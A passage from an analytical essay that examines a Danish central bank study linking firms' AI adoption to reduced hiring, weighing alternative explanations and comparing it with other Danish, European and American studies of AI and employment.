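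The June measure of exposure counts only employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023. If the September paper does the same, a firm that began using AI in 2024 and then cut its hiring would add to the composition part.

### Firms that already used AI

In June, Bonin and colleagues reported that "always-adopters" drove the industry results, while employment grew at firms that never adopted AI. The always-adopters are presumably firms that already used AI when the survey data began. The study's main comparison leaves them out.

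So the industry losses in the June version came largely from a different group of firms than the firm-level gap did. These firms might have been cutting their hiring because they had used AI for longer, or they might have shared some other problem. The researchers don't know when these firms adopted AI, so they can't compare the firms' employment before and after.

The June finding is also a little hard to fit with the September explanation. If firms in exposed industries were generally shrinking, we might expect those without AI to be shrinking too. Both findings could be true if most of the growth at firms that never adopted AI was in less exposed industries. Or the September decomposition may count long-standing AI users among the firms that were shrinking anyway, in which case some of the "composition" part would be a decline at firms that use AI.

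### Young workers across the country

The fall at adopters was sharpest among young workers, so the researchers also checked how young people were doing across Denmark. The June slides chart employment rates and hourly wages by age group, with each series set to 100 at the start of 2023. For example, if an age group's employment rate fell from 70% to 68.6%, its index would fall from 100 to 98.

Bonin and colleagues saw "no clear aggregate divergence" between the age groups after 2023, and found the same in AKU, Denmark's labour force survey. This is good evidence against a collapse in work for young Danes, but it is weak evidence about the adopters. If smaller adopters employed 1.5% of young workers and now employ 20% fewer of them, the number of young people with jobs would fall by only 0.3%, even if none of the young people they would otherwise have hired found other work.

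The index also covers young people in every occupation, so it could stay almost flat if their employment fell in exposed occupations, as happened in the American payroll data, but grew in others.

Unlike the comparison of firms, the wage chart could reveal a fall in pay across a whole occupation, provided the fall was large and affected many young people. If only young designers and programmers were paid less, the chart would show little of the change because it also includes waiters and electricians of the same age.

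*AI og effekten på jobs kompetencekrav og løn*, a research brief from Aarhus University, similarly reports no fall in the number of jobs since ChatGPT came out, but a significant fall in employment among young people in highly exposed professions. Employment in exposed professions rose among people over 50. The brief discusses a study of German workers in a Danish context, so these results may not describe Denmark.

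Major similarly reports that few international studies have found effects on whole economies, though some have found that young people in exposed occupations have more trouble getting hired, without any rise in layoffs. He argues that early changes may not appear in national figures if they affect only some occupations or age groups.

### Did the missing recruits find other jobs?

"The transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark," Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, said in a statement quoted by Xinhua. She added that total employment has not fallen, so the people whom firms using AI no longer hire seem to have found jobs elsewhere. According to B.T., she thinks Denmark's flexible labour market and widespread digitalisation put it in a good position to benefit from AI.

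The claim that people found other jobs is an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. If the missing jobs amount to 0.2% of total employment, the shortfall is too small to show in the national figure, which would look much the same whether all of the people who weren't hired found other work or none did.

If the firms had dismissed people, researchers could look up each worker in the wage register and see whether another employer was paying them six months later. But nobody knows who would have got a job that a firm never advertised. That person may have been hired by a competitor, taken a worse job, stayed at university longer or become unemployed. Krogstrup's explanation is still a reasonable guess, because most people who miss out on one job in a growing labour market find another. The authors were similarly cautious in June, when they wrote "apparently".

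The study found that adopters hired less than comparable firms. Whether this is the start of a transformation caused by AI is a matter of interpretation. Myllerup reported that Krogstrup regards the result as a concrete sign that firms are adapting to AI. Computerworld's *Nationalbanken slår fast* (2026) was less cautious, running under the headline that AI is already taking jobs from the young and well educated.

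According to Computerworld, Krogstrup told the business news site Finans that these groups are affected because young people and graduates often get routine tasks, which AI can more easily take over. The study's results by age, education and occupation are consistent with this, but they don't show which tasks the missing recruits would have done.

### What could happen later

Krogstrup expects the effects to come gradually and thinks the labour market is strong enough to prevent a large wave of unemployment, though she wouldn't rule one out. She said employment could fall in the longer run, or rise if AI leads to enough new firms and kinds of job. She summed up the bank's attitude as worried but positive. In its analysis for general readers, the bank expects only a limited effect on employment in the short run.

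A study of what happened up to late 2025 can't test these forecasts. In June, the researchers said they were working on a model of the effects on the whole economy.

We can roughly estimate the effect on total employment by assuming that later adopters will follow the same path as the early ones. Suppose firms with fewer than 100 full-time jobs employ 40% of workers, half of these workers are at firms that adopt AI, and employment at all of those adopters ends up 15% below trend. The shortfall would then be 3% of total employment (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.15), or about 70,000 jobs out of 2.4 million. That would be hard to miss in the national figures, unless other firms hired more people.

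The 40% and the half are invented, but more small firms will probably adopt AI. Computerworld cites figures from Statistics Denmark showing that 88% of firms with at least 250 employees already use AI, so most of the firms not yet using it are smaller. Still, the small firms that started in 2023 were unusual, and later adopters may use AI for less important work or have more room to grow. The calculation shows only that an effect too small to see today could become visible if it spread.

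### Other Danish views

The wider Danish debate that autumn was mostly about what AI might do in future. Researchers at CAISA, a Danish centre for research on AI in society, warned against treating the number of tasks AI can do as a forecast of job losses (Morsing 2026, *Vi ved ikke, hvor mange job AI vil koste*). Their warning applies to figures such as Abildgren and Jensen's estimate that 21% of Danish jobs are at risk, but less to the new study, which counts the people firms employed.

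The labour movement's economic think tank, Arbejderbevægelsens Erhvervsråd, has focused on training. Its senior analyst Frederik Olsen said in B.T.'s *Ekspert er optimistisk trods frygt for AI på arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) that Denmark must invest in further training if employees are to keep benefiting from AI. The article also reported a survey in which the public was much more confident that AI would benefit companies than that it would benefit employees. Further training could help a bookkeeper move to another job in the same firm, but it would do less for a new graduate who has not yet found a job. The Danish results suggest that people in that position are the most affected so far.

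## Did AI cause the gap?

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. In a footnote, they say they document differences between firms that chose to use AI and similar firms that did not, and that AI use and employment are "likely jointly determined by an overarching strategy".

For example, two marketing agencies, each with 40 staff, buy an AI writing tool in 2023. The first agency's owner is nearing retirement and has decided to stop expanding, so she would have cut back on hiring anyway. The second agency's owner wants more clients without more staff, which is possible only because the tool writes the first drafts. Both report using AI, and their payrolls look the same, but AI reduced hiring only at the second agency. Researchers might be able to distinguish the two by their sales, which would keep growing only at the second agency.

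Much of the coverage, like the headline in B.T., left out this caution. Politiken wrote in its list of most-read articles that Danish firms were hiring markedly fewer people "because of AI". Johannesson (2026), in *Tager AI dit job?*, a commentary in the newspaper Jyllands-Posten, summed up the bank's message as being that AI reduces the number of jobs, and contrasted it with the view of Dansk Industri, a business organisation, that AI creates more. Xinhua was more careful and wrote that firms hire fewer workers "after" adopting AI. The paper is not entirely consistent, because it uses the phrase "employment effects" in its subtitle and describes these effects on its cover as concentrated in smaller firms.

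### Was the earlier trend too steep?

The pre-trend serves as an estimate of how adopters would have grown without AI, but it comes from 2021 and 2022, when firms were recovering from the pandemic. Some were replacing staff they had let go, and others were expanding to meet a burst of demand. Growth of this kind ends by itself, but extending the pre-trend assumes that it continues.

The table follows an invented firm that grew by 5% a year during the recovery and then by its normal 2% a year. AI has no effect on the firm.

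| Invented firm (FTEs) | Pre-trend | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0% |
| End of 2023 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 2.9% |
| End of 2024 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 5.6% |
| End of 2025 | 57.9 | 53.1 | 8.3% |

An error of three percentage points a year therefore produces a shortfall that grows almost linearly, as the Danish gap did, and is very close to the published 6% after two years.

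But if the same error applied to non-adopters, they would be 8.3% short too, and there would be no gap between the two groups. The error matters only if adopters' trends are overestimated more than those of non-adopters in the same industry. To produce the whole 11% by the end of 2025, the overestimate would have to be about four percentage points a year larger for adopters than for non-adopters. Among small firms, it wouldn't take much to produce a difference that large.

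Suppose every small firm normally grows by 2% a year, but in 2021 and 2022 half of them grew by 17% a year and the other half shrank by 13% a year. A firm with 12 people would have gained or lost about two people a year. Growing firms have more money and more confident managers, so they may be a little more likely to try AI. If 63% of adopters had been growing in those two years, compared with 50% of non-adopters, and every firm then returned to its normal growth, adopters would end up about 11% behind after three years.

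Large firms' growth varies less. If their good and bad runs meant growth of 5% and −1%, the same imbalance between adopters and non-adopters would produce a gap of only 2%, which the researchers could easily fail to distinguish from zero. An overestimated trend could also explain why the gap appears only among smaller firms. We think it is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation, because it accounts for the study's central result without further assumptions about small firms.

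Comparing firms within industries removes any recovery that a whole industry shared, such as the rehiring at hotels and restaurants. The explanation also requires adopters to have been doing better than their competitors, and it is not clear that they were. Pulito and colleagues conclude that AI adoption in Danish firms depends little on performance, although a firm can grow quickly without being especially productive.

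If the gap did widen faster in 2025, that is weak evidence that AI caused it, because a constant error in the trend would widen the gap by the same number of log points each year. But the Danmarks Nationalbank study describes the widening as roughly linear, so we shouldn't rely heavily on this evidence.

The robustness checks in the June slides don't show whether this explanation is right. Bonin and colleagues used the same kind of trend under all three sets of weights, and the slides don't list earlier growth among the characteristics used to match non-adopters to adopters. If the June trends started in 2018, when the monthly panel begins, the recovery years would have influenced them less, and the fall of about 8% over two years would be good evidence against this explanation. But the slides give the trend period only as "pre-2023".

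### The missing gap before 2023

Researchers who compare two groups usually check that the groups moved together before the event. If adopters had grown by 6% a year before 2023 and non-adopters by 2%, an ordinary comparison would show that the groups already differed. The Danish study subtracts each firm's own trend line, which removes any steady difference of this kind. The close match between the two groups before 2023 is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

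The check can still reveal changes in growth within the two years, but not very well. For example, a consultancy might grow by 8% in 2021, slow to 2% in 2022 and continue at 2% a year. The best-fitting straight line through 2021 and 2022 rises by about 5% a year. The firm is 1.4 log points above this line at the end of 2021 and 1.4 below it at the end of 2022, so on a chart it would seem to follow its trend closely. By the end of 2025, it is 10 log points below the line, even though its growth last changed at the beginning of 2022, a year before it adopted AI.

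If adopters' growth slowed in this way in 2022 and non-adopters' growth did not, the study would show almost no gap before 2023 and a large one afterwards. A better check would be to fit the trends to 2021 alone and see whether the two groups miss their predictions for 2022 by the same amount. The researchers could also run a placebo test, pretending that adopters started using AI in an earlier year and looking for a gap where none should exist. The pandemic makes this harder, since few recent years were normal.

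### Were exposed jobs already in trouble?

There is evidence that a slowdown did occur in the United States in 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. It estimates unemployment risk, the probability that a worker was claiming unemployment benefits, for each state and each of 22 broad groups of occupations.

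This risk is normally 20 to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The difference began to shrink quickly in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. After the release, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off, although we would expect it to keep rising if the spread of AI were causing the increase.

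Interest rates fit the timing better. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Frank and colleagues found no significant further deterioration after ChatGPT's release when they allowed for the possibility that exposed occupations respond more strongly to interest rates. The same kind of regression showed a large deterioration if interest rates were left out. A researcher who dated AI's arrival to November 2022 and ignored interest rates would therefore have attributed the whole change to AI.

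Frank and colleagues also name other possible causes. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, remote work changed which junior jobs firms wanted to fill, and an American tax change in 2022 made software developers more expensive. They do not choose between these causes. The tax change is unlikely to have mattered much in Denmark, but the others could have.

However, unemployment claims are a poor measure of hiring, because they cover people who have lost a job, and the Danish gap came from people firms never hired. Frank and colleagues therefore followed more than ten million graduates through their LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 took fewer jobs highly exposed to AI in their first months of work than earlier graduates had, and this shortfall also began before ChatGPT. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests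 that the job market was weak for graduates in general.

Some of Frank and colleagues' results do fit an AI explanation. Graduates who took jobs more exposed to AI used to earn a salary premium, and about 70% of it disappeared in jobs that started after ChatGPT's release. Their conclusion also conflicts with that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that the shortfall among young Americans remained after they excluded technology firms and allowed for interest rates and remote work. Frank and colleagues reply that this shortfall shrinks after accounting for education, and that it widened gradually, with no jump in November 2022. But firms also adopted AI gradually, so the lack of a jump doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

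If employers across Denmark wanted fewer people in exposed occupations, adopters would lose a larger share of their jobs than non-adopters, because more of their jobs are in those occupations. But we can put a limit on this effect. By the rough calculation in the section on workers, about 22% of adopters' jobs are in exposed occupations. If employment in those occupations fell by 25% at every firm, whether or not it used AI, adopters would lose 5.5% of their jobs. A non-adopter with half as many exposed jobs would lose about 2.8%, so the gap would be less than 3%. Even if non-adopters had no exposed jobs, the gap would be 5.5%, half of the published 11%.

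A general fall in demand for exposed occupations can explain part of the gap, but not most of it unless the fall was steeper at adopters. It could have been, because two firms in the same industry can employ programmers for different reasons, one to keep its payment system running and the other to build new products. When borrowing becomes expensive, the firm building new products has more reason to stop hiring, and it may also be the one that tried AI first.

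Frank and colleagues write that researchers need records linking workers and firms, with data on actual AI use, to separate AI's effect from these other forces. The Danish study has such records, so its comparison between firms in the same industry and month is much harder to dismiss than comparisons of occupations before and after ChatGPT. However, its trends could still hide a slowdown that began in 2022.

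### The firms in the comparison group

The gap also depends on what happened at firms without AI, and there were fewer of these each year. If few firms stopped using AI, about a third of those without it in 2023 had started using it by 2025, and more than half had according to the 2026 figures in B.T.

In June, Bonin and colleagues left out the firms that started using AI in 2024 or 2025, so they selected their comparison group by something firms did later. Suppose the third of firms without AI in 2023 that started later were mainly firms in difficulty that bought AI to save money, and they ended up 9% below their trends for reasons unrelated to AI, while the other two-thirds stayed exactly on trend. All the firms without AI in 2023 would then average 3% below trend. Dropping the late starters would remove that fall from the comparison group and make the gap three points too large. If the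 late starters were instead the most successful firms, the gap would be too small.

We don't know which of these is closer to the truth. The June estimate of 14% might be a sign of the problem, because it came from the version that gave more weight to non-adopters resembling adopters. Adopters were larger and paid better than other firms, so this version relies heavily on large, well-paying firms that never took up AI. By 2025 there were few of these, and they may have had unusual reasons for doing without it. To get round this, the researchers could compare adopters with late starters until the late starters took up AI, although this would shorten the study period.

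Comparison firms may also have hired the people whom adopters turned away. If ten adopters each hire three fewer people and ten competitors each hire three more, the gap between them is six people per firm, twice the reduction at each adopter.

In practice the overstatement is probably smaller, since firms without AI greatly outnumbered adopters in 2023. If there were six non-adopters for every adopter, all the same size, each non-adopter would gain a sixth of what an adopter lost. A gap of 11% would then consist of a 9.4% fall at adopters and a 1.6% rise at non-adopters. In information and communication, where a third of firms already used AI, the ratio was closer to two to one, and the same gap would imply a fall of about 7.3% at adopters. These calculations give the largest possible overstatement at each ratio, because they assume that every worker the adopters didn't hire went to a comparison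 firm.

This problem can't explain the whole gap either, because smaller adopters were about 15% below their own pre-trends, a measure that doesn't depend on other firms. But it complicates Krogstrup's reassuring suggestion that the missing recruits found work elsewhere. The more of them who went to competitors without AI, the more the gap overstates the shortfall at the adopters.

Competition can also make the gap understate AI's effect. If an adopter uses AI to cut its prices and takes customers from a firm without AI, that firm may stop hiring too. The comparison group then falls below its trend because of AI, which narrows the gap.

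Unreported AI use has a similar result. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) describes chatbots as part of everyday white-collar work in Denmark, used by marketing staff to draft advertisements and by IT support workers to solve users' problems. Many of these people presumably work at firms that said they did not use AI. If AI reduced employment equally wherever people used it, and 30% of the non-adopters actually used it, the study would capture only 70% of the effect. An 11% gap would then mean a true effect of almost 16%.

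Hidden users can therefore make a real gap look smaller, but they can't easily create a false one. However, if staff at many firms use chatbots anyway, the firms that answer yes in the survey may be those whose managers have a plan for AI, and those managers may also have plans for the payroll. This would be the common strategy mentioned in the study's footnote.

### The case for AI

The best evidence that AI played a part comes from the firms that adopted it, where employment fell 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below trend in others. A lost customer, an expensive loan or a cautious owner would usually slow hiring across a firm, for warehouse workers as well as accountants, so none of these alone would explain so large a difference between occupations.

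Large adopters strengthen this argument. They too shifted employment from exposed occupations to others, and an overestimated trend for the whole firm can't explain that shift, because their total employment stayed on trend. We would expect this change from firms that had found a substitute for some of their office work.

Still, the occupational pattern doesn't rule out every alternative, because employment in exposed occupations may have been on a steeper trend than in the rest. If an adopter hired programmers and analysts unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, a return to normal would leave it further behind in those jobs than in others. It would also cause the sharp fall in staff with less than two years' tenure. A firm with 50 people, ten of whom leave each year, needs 12.5 hires a year to grow by 5% and 11 to grow by 2%. The number of newcomers therefore falls when a hiring boom ends, even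 if the firm doesn't use AI.

To exclude a boom and bust that affected exposed jobs everywhere, we would compare the gap between exposed and other jobs at adopters with the same gap at non-adopters. If exposed jobs fell 18 percentage points further than other jobs at adopters, only three of those points would be specific to firms with AI if the gap at non-adopters was 15 points, and all 18 would be if non-adopters had no gap. The introduction to the September paper gives falls of 25% and 7% for adopters but does not say how exposed jobs fared at non-adopters. If these two falls were measured relative to non-adopters, as the 11% was, they already exclude a boom and bust that both groups shared.

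A common strategy behind both AI adoption and job cuts is harder to exclude. An owner who wants to cut overheads will probably start with administration and marketing, where many of the exposed jobs are, and may buy an AI tool as part of the same plan. Even perfect data on occupations would not show whether the owner would have made the cuts without the tool. Researchers can get closer to an answer by finding firms that adopted AI for reasons outside their control. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, tried to do this for other European firms by using adoption rates at similar American firms.

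Managers' own reports don't fit well with a large effect of AI. About half of the Danish adopters say that AI has not yet been profitable, but a firm that could do without a seventh of its staff because of AI should have noticed the savings. If only the half that found AI profitable had reduced hiring, those firms would have to be about 22% behind on average to produce an overall gap of 11%, and the smaller ones about 30% behind. The survey figure includes firms that had just started using AI, so early adopters may have found it profitable more often. But a 30% gap at half of the small adopters seems too large to attribute to the tools available in 2023 and 2024.

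Firms could also have cut hiring before AI saved them any money, because of what they expected it to do later, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested for the United States. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that counts against this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans accordingly. They instead expected higher productivity and new kinds of jobs, and planned more training.

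AI probably accounts for some of the gap, because no other explanation fits the shift between occupations at both small and large adopters as naturally. It is much less likely to account for all of the 15% shortfall at smaller firms, because a modest difference in luck before 2023 could produce one of about that size.

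## Why do other studies find no loss, or even growth?

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a study of Danish workplaces by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, uses the same wage register as the central bank's paper but finds no change in employment where employers adopted AI chatbots. Three studies of European and American firms found that those using AI heavily either lost no jobs or hired more. In a survey of executives in four countries, more than nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on the number of people their firms employed.

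### The other Danish study

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. In late 2024, they invited 115,000 people in these occupations to take a survey, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it. They followed these people and their workplaces in the register until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

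They counted a worker as an adopter if he or she had used a chatbot at work, and a workplace as an adopter if its staff reported that the employer encouraged them to use one. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% prohibited it. Where employers had taken no initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. These shares were 76% and 18% where the employer encouraged use, and 93% and 28% where it also provided its own chatbot and training.

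The researchers then used difference-in-differences. For each month, they measured how much earnings and hours had changed since November 2022, and compared the changes for adopters with those for others in the same occupation. They also subtracted one common trend for all adopters and then estimated an average effect for each year. Bonin and colleagues instead subtract a separate trend for every firm.

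Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% if not, but these gaps were already that large before ChatGPT existed. The yearly estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no measurable change in earnings.

Total hours also followed a similar path at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not, and the estimates again rule out effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged use did not replace staff faster than others, and employees who were there before ChatGPT did not lose hours.

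Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career jobs had declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, and the margin of error rules out an extra fall of more than 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged use, their adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the decline (0.43 × 0.33).

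Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking AI-written text or, for teachers, detecting AI-written homework. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers have so far adapted to AI by reorganising work instead of changing how much labour they use.

The results for individual workers don't conflict with the central bank's study, which found no effect on wages either. They can't show whether firms hired fewer people, because everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. Someone who applied to an accountancy firm in 2023 and was turned away would be in the survey only if they had found similar work elsewhere.

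The workplace results do conflict. Bonin and colleagues found a gap of about 6% after two years, three times the largest effect consistent with the other Danish study.

### European firms

Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States, combining a survey of firms' investment with company accounts. They found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run without reducing employment. Wages were higher at adopting firms. The productivity gain was largest at medium and large firms, and the researchers attribute it to more capital per worker.

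Their method addresses the problem that firms choose whether to use AI. The marketing agency owner who was close to retirement, in the earlier example, affects her own agency's employment but has no influence on how many American marketing agencies use AI. The researchers therefore matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt. This is an instrumental-variable method, and in its simplest form the calculation is:

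effect of adoption = difference in outcome ÷ difference in adoption

Suppose 50% of European firms use AI when their American peers mostly do, and 25% use it when their peers mostly don't. If productivity is 1% higher in the first group, and the 25-point difference in adoption is the only reason, adopting AI must raise a firm's productivity by 4% (0.01 ÷ 0.25). The published estimate comes from a fuller version of this comparison.

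The main assumption is that American firms' AI use is related to European firms' employment only through the European firms' own AI use. That would be wrong if, for example, demand for software rose in both America and Europe, because software companies use a lot of AI and would have hired more people anyway. The division also magnifies errors. If a shared boom raised employment by 0.5% at the European firms whose peers use AI, the calculation would attribute a 2% rise to AI, which could hide a real loss of the same size.

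*Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, used a 2025 survey of about 5,300 euro area firms to compare those that said their workforce had grown, stayed the same or shrunk in the current quarter. The comparison controlled for size, age, industry, country, sales, profits and investment. Firms that used AI were no more or less likely to be adding staff than other firms. But those that used it heavily were about 4% more likely to be adding staff, and those that invested in it were nearly 2% more likely.

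The 4% is a difference in the chance of hiring, not in the number of jobs. If 20 of every 100 other firms were adding staff, about 24 of every 100 heavy users would be. If those four extra firms each grew by 5%, average employment would be only 0.2% higher.

The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether AI came before the hiring. A firm that has just won a large contract may take on people and buy AI tools in the same month. The positive effect came from small firms, the group that accounted for the loss in Denmark, while employment at large firms showed no relationship with AI.

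*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear industry-level relationship between AI adoption and employment changes in Europe or the United States. That fits the Danish finding that only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries came from adoption.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity.

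In an earlier abstract, more than 80% of firms report no impact on "either employment or productivity". That is consistent with 90% of firms reporting no effect on employment and 89% reporting none on productivity, because the share reporting no effect on either must then be between 79% and 89%.

The 90% also seems to include firms that don't use AI. If all the firms that reported an effect were among the 69% that use AI, up to one in seven of those reported a change in employment, though in some cases it was an increase.

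The same executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, about two thirds of it through reduced hiring. American executives expected a cut of 1.2%. Even these forecasts are far below the 11% that Bonin and colleagues found over a similar period.

### American firms that pay for AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports employment growth of about 10% at the firms that spent most on AI per employee. The sample is 21,559 American customers of Ramp, a payments company that supplied the spending records and employs two of the three authors. The third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied monthly employment figures built from online professional profiles.

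A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, so five people with $20 monthly subscriptions would be enough. The researchers ranked adopters by their early AI spending per employee. The top third, 1,664 firms with an average of 27 employees, spent about $34 per employee a month. The rest spent about $3 and averaged 193 employees.

They compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would, at a similar level of spending. Over the first two years, employment at firms that spent heavily on AI was on average 10.2% higher than at these later adopters, and entry-level employment was 12.0% higher. Employment did not change significantly at firms that spent less.

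The average covers a lead that grew steeply over time. Heavy spenders were about 7% ahead after six months, 21% after a year and 57% after two years, although few firms had adopted early enough to contribute to the last figure. Software costing $34 per employee a month seems unlikely to have made these firms more than 50% larger than they would otherwise have been. More likely, many were young companies that bought AI while they were expanding for other reasons. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money will probably buy software and hire people in the same few months.

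The growth was also statistically clear in only one sector, Information, which includes software, internet and media companies. There it was about 13%.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Who is in it | What counts as adoption | Period after adoption | Comparison | Employment result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonin and colleagues | Private firms in Denmark's IT survey | First reported AI use in 2023 | To late 2025 | Own earlier trend, then firms without AI in the same industry | 11% lower, all of it from firms with under 100 FTEs |
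| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations | Worker has used a chatbot, or employer encourages it | To December 2024 | Change since November 2022 among others in the same occupation | No change, with a margin of 2% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Over 12,000 EU and US firms | AI use, as predicted from American peers | Short run | Firms with higher and lower predicted adoption | No loss, productivity up 4% |
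| Lebastard and Sondermann | About 5,300 euro area firms | Any use, or heavy use | One snapshot in 2025 | Firms with similar size, sales and profits | Heavy users about 4% more likely to add staff |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Any current use | Three years to the winter of 2025–26 | Executives' own judgement | Over 90% report no effect |
| Kharazian and colleagues | 21,559 US firms | At least $100 a month for three months | Up to two years, ending February 2026 | Firms that adopted later | 10.2% higher in the top third by spending, no change in the rest |

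The use of annual rather than monthly data explains little of the disagreement. Aldasoro and colleagues used annual accounts, which could have hidden a loss, since the Danmarks Nationalbank result also fell within the margin of error when the bank's researchers tried annual data. But the other Danish study and the Ramp study both used monthly records and still found no loss.

The other possible explanation is that some studies rely on executives' opinions. As in the British survey of small firms, executives may overlook people they never hired. That could explain why the executives' answers differ from the Danish payrolls, but it doesn't explain the euro area study, which asked firms how their workforce had changed and worked out the relationship with AI from their answers.

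### Why the two Danish studies differ

The central bank's data run almost a year longer, and the gap it found widened from 6% to 11% over those extra months. The longer period can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies already disagreed at the end of 2024.

How long the employers had been using AI by then matters more. Bonin and colleagues followed firms that had all started by about January 2024, according to the June slides. Humlum and Vestergaard identified workplaces by what their staff reported in late 2024, and some employers may have begun encouraging chatbots only a few months before. If employers started at an even pace over 2023 and 2024, they had used AI for a year on average by the end of 2024. The central bank's gap would have been about 3% after one year, much closer to the 2% limit.

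The same reasoning applies to young workers. If total employment at adopters fell by 3% and early-career employment by 6%, the early-career share would drop from 8% to about 7.75%, too little for the workplace study to detect. If the falls were 6% and 12%, the share would drop by half a percentage point, which the study should have detected.

Employer size probably explains much of the rest. Humlum and Vestergaard drew workplaces at random within each occupation, but a workplace could enter the analysis only if someone there answered, and about 22% of the people invited did. If people answered independently, a workplace with one office clerk had a 22% chance of being included, and one with ten had about a 91% chance. Unless weights corrected for this, larger workplaces had far more influence on the result.

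If only small firms fall behind, weighting firms by their number of staff makes the gap much smaller. In the earlier example of 100 adopters, it cut the gap from 11% to 2.5%. The same proportional reduction would turn a 3% gap into less than 1%, well within the margin of error. However, the central bank's researchers still reported the same pattern in June when they gave larger firms more weight, so firm size is a less certain explanation than this arithmetic suggests.

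The smallest workplaces could also drop out of the survey because they had cut jobs. Suppose 100 small workshops each had one bookkeeper in 2022, and ten of them used AI instead of hiring a replacement when the bookkeeper left. By June 2024, those ten would have no bookkeeper to invite, so the survey would cover only the other 90 and show no loss.

The two studies also cover different kinds of AI. The central bank's study counted firms as AI users if they used machine learning or automated workflows, which were more common than text generation among Danish AI users in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard asked only about chatbots. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives some reason to treat these separately. It found that among American firms, putting AI into business functions and investing in it were associated with falling employment, but workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not, after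 controlling for the other two. Automating invoice handling can eliminate a job, while a clerk who writes emails faster may spend the time saved on other work.

Chatbot use was also common in the comparison group, where 41% of staff had used one, compared with 76% at the other workplaces. If the effect on jobs were proportional to that share, the comparison would capture only 35% of the effect at a workplace where everyone used chatbots. The 2% limit would then allow a full effect of almost 6%. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found that the 11 occupations together kept a stable 20% of all hours worked in Denmark before and after chatbots arrived, which is evidence against a hidden loss of that size.

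It is harder to assess how *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* handles earlier growth. Its yearly estimates subtract a trend fitted to the whole period, including the months after ChatGPT's release. A gap that widens steadily looks like a trend, so this method removes part of it. For chatbot users' moves into new occupations, the monthly estimates show an effect of about 4% of a full-time job at the end of 2024, but the yearly ones show only 1.3%. The monthly employment estimates don't have this problem, and they show no gap either.

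These monthly estimates don't project earlier growth forward. If the central bank's pre-trends are too steep because they come from the recovery years of 2021 and 2022, we would expect its study to show a gap and the other to show none, as they do. We think shorter experience with AI and less influence from small firms could together explain the difference without this error, but the evidence doesn't rule the error out.

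### Why some studies find growth

Two researchers can study the same firm and disagree about whether its employment rose or fell after it adopted AI. Suppose the firm's workforce grew by 9% a year before adoption and 6% a year afterwards, while a firm without AI grew by 2% a year throughout.

| Invented firms, two years after adoption | Adopter | Firm without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since adoption | 12.4% | 4.0% |
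| Employment compared with the other firm, both starting at 100 | 8.0% higher | 7.4% lower |
| Employment compared with own earlier trend | 5.4% lower | 0% |

Comparing growth after adoption gives the adopter a gain of 8%, while the central bank's method gives a loss of 5.4%, close to the published 6%. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows what would have happened without AI.

The figures in this example are plausible. In the year before they adopted AI, the heavy spenders studied by Kharazian and colleagues typically grew by 8.9%, compared with 1.6% in 2024 at firms that never adopted. The researchers recognised the problem and preferred to compare adopters with firms that adopted later, whose earlier growth was much more similar. But the match was imperfect for heavy spenders, whose employment already differed significantly from that of later adopters in 3 of the 11 months tested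 before adoption. With a 5% error rate, we would expect about one such month in 20 by chance, although false positives tend to cluster in neighbouring months.

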